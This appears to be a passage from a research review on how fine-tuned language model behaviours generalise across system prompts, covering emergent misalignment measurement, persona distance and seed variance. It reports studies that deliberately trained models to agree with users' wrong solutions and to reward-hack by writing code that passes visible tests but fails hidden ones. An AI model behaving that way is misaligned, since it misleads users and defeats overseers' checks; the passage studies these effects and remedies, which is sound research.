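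Measurements of emergent misalignment should be interpreted with some caution. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tested 8 models and 13 fine-tuning datasets for eight kinds of misbehaviour. They found that models with similar overall rates could misbehave in very different ways. They also note that the usual rates depend on a small set of questions, the choice of judge and the thresholds. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples at first seemed to reverse the misalignment almost immediately, but this was largely due to differences in response length. When the lengths were made equal, models repeatedly became misaligned and recovered.

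### A system prompt as a frozen variable

The closest counterpart to a frozen variable in current language models is a *system prompt*, an instruction that precedes a conversation, because developers often use the same one throughout fine-tuning. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how fine-tuned models behave under other prompts. They trained two models on four behaviours: mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly, agreeing with users' wrong solutions, and writing code that passes the visible tests but fails hidden ones (a form of *reward hacking*). They used 15 system prompts for each behaviour and trained a separate copy of each model with each prompt, producing 120 fine-tuned models.

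Let p be 1 if the training prompt is present and 0 otherwise. Fine-tuning covers only p = 1, so "always mention goblins" and "mention goblins if p = 1" fit the data equally well. A single linear layer would carry half of the change over to p = 0. In the language models, the proportion varied with the training prompt. A behaviour learned under "You are a helpful assistant" spread widely, while behaviours learned under some other prompts appeared mostly when those prompts were present.

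Zhao, Wu and colleagues measured narrowness as the rate of a behaviour under its training prompt minus the average rate under other prompts. Before fine-tuning, they also measured how far each system prompt moved the model's internal activations from their default state. The further a prompt moved the activations, the narrower the behaviour tended to be, with average correlations of 0.72 for one model and 0.59 for the other.

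They then tested whether the distance between the prompt and the default matters. Before teaching any of the behaviours, they trained a model under a "playful" prompt to respond to web text as it would by default, which brought the prompt much closer to the default. Narrowness fell from 26.0 to 5.6 percentage points for agreeing with wrong solutions, from 18.5 to about zero for reward hacking, and from 61.9 to 51.3 for goblins. The examples of each behaviour were the same with and without the first stage, so the difference came from where training started.

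A penalty on changes to a chosen reference persona instead kept behaviours from spreading. In reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards, the penalty reduced reward hacking from 42–55% to at most 0.2% under every prompt tested, and the model kept its gains in accuracy. Like the remedies for the Boolean tasks, the penalty adds information that the examples lack, namely a decision about which behaviour should not change.

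### Where the comparison breaks down

Most of the exact results assume that training starts from zero or small random weights, but fine-tuning starts from weights already trained on an enormous range of text. That text covers many inputs that the fine-tuning data leave out, and it has already shaped how the model responds to them. For commercial models, outsiders can rarely check whether an input missing from the fine-tuning data was covered in pretraining.

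Broad pretraining may also make runs more alike. *PolyPythias* (2025) compares fifty pretraining runs and finds that accuracy is generally consistent across seeds, except in two outlier runs whose loss jumped suddenly. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) finds that the predictions of models with different seeds move apart during training, then come back together in larger models but never in smaller ones.

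Models that perform similarly on standard tests can still differ in other ways. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained the language model BERT five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times to score how similar two sentences are. The 100 resulting models' scores correlated about equally well with human ratings, from 0.87 to 0.90. But the correlation between a model's gender associations for professions and the actual share of women in those professions ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

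Ordinary models also fit their data imperfectly, so not every disagreement points to a structural gap. Two of the ImageNet copies disagreed on 16% of ordinary test images, which come from the same source as the training data. More photographs from that source could reduce such disagreements, and the experiment does not show how much of the larger disagreement on ObjectNet has the same cause. Noise also affects fine-tuning. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), one small Llama model's final harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82, depending on the seed. Fine-tuning made the models substantially more harmful in every case, so the seed affected only the size of the increase.

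The most basic difference is that language models often have no target defined on all inputs. The product of two numbers is the same whether or not it appears in the training data, but what a chatbot should do under a new system prompt depends on what people want from it. A developer who teaches a model to reason briefly may want it to do so under every prompt, in which case a narrow result is a failure. With reward hacking, the narrow result is the less harmful one. In both cases the fine-tuning data leave open whether the behavior should be narrow or broad, so a general preference for either would be wrong in one of them.
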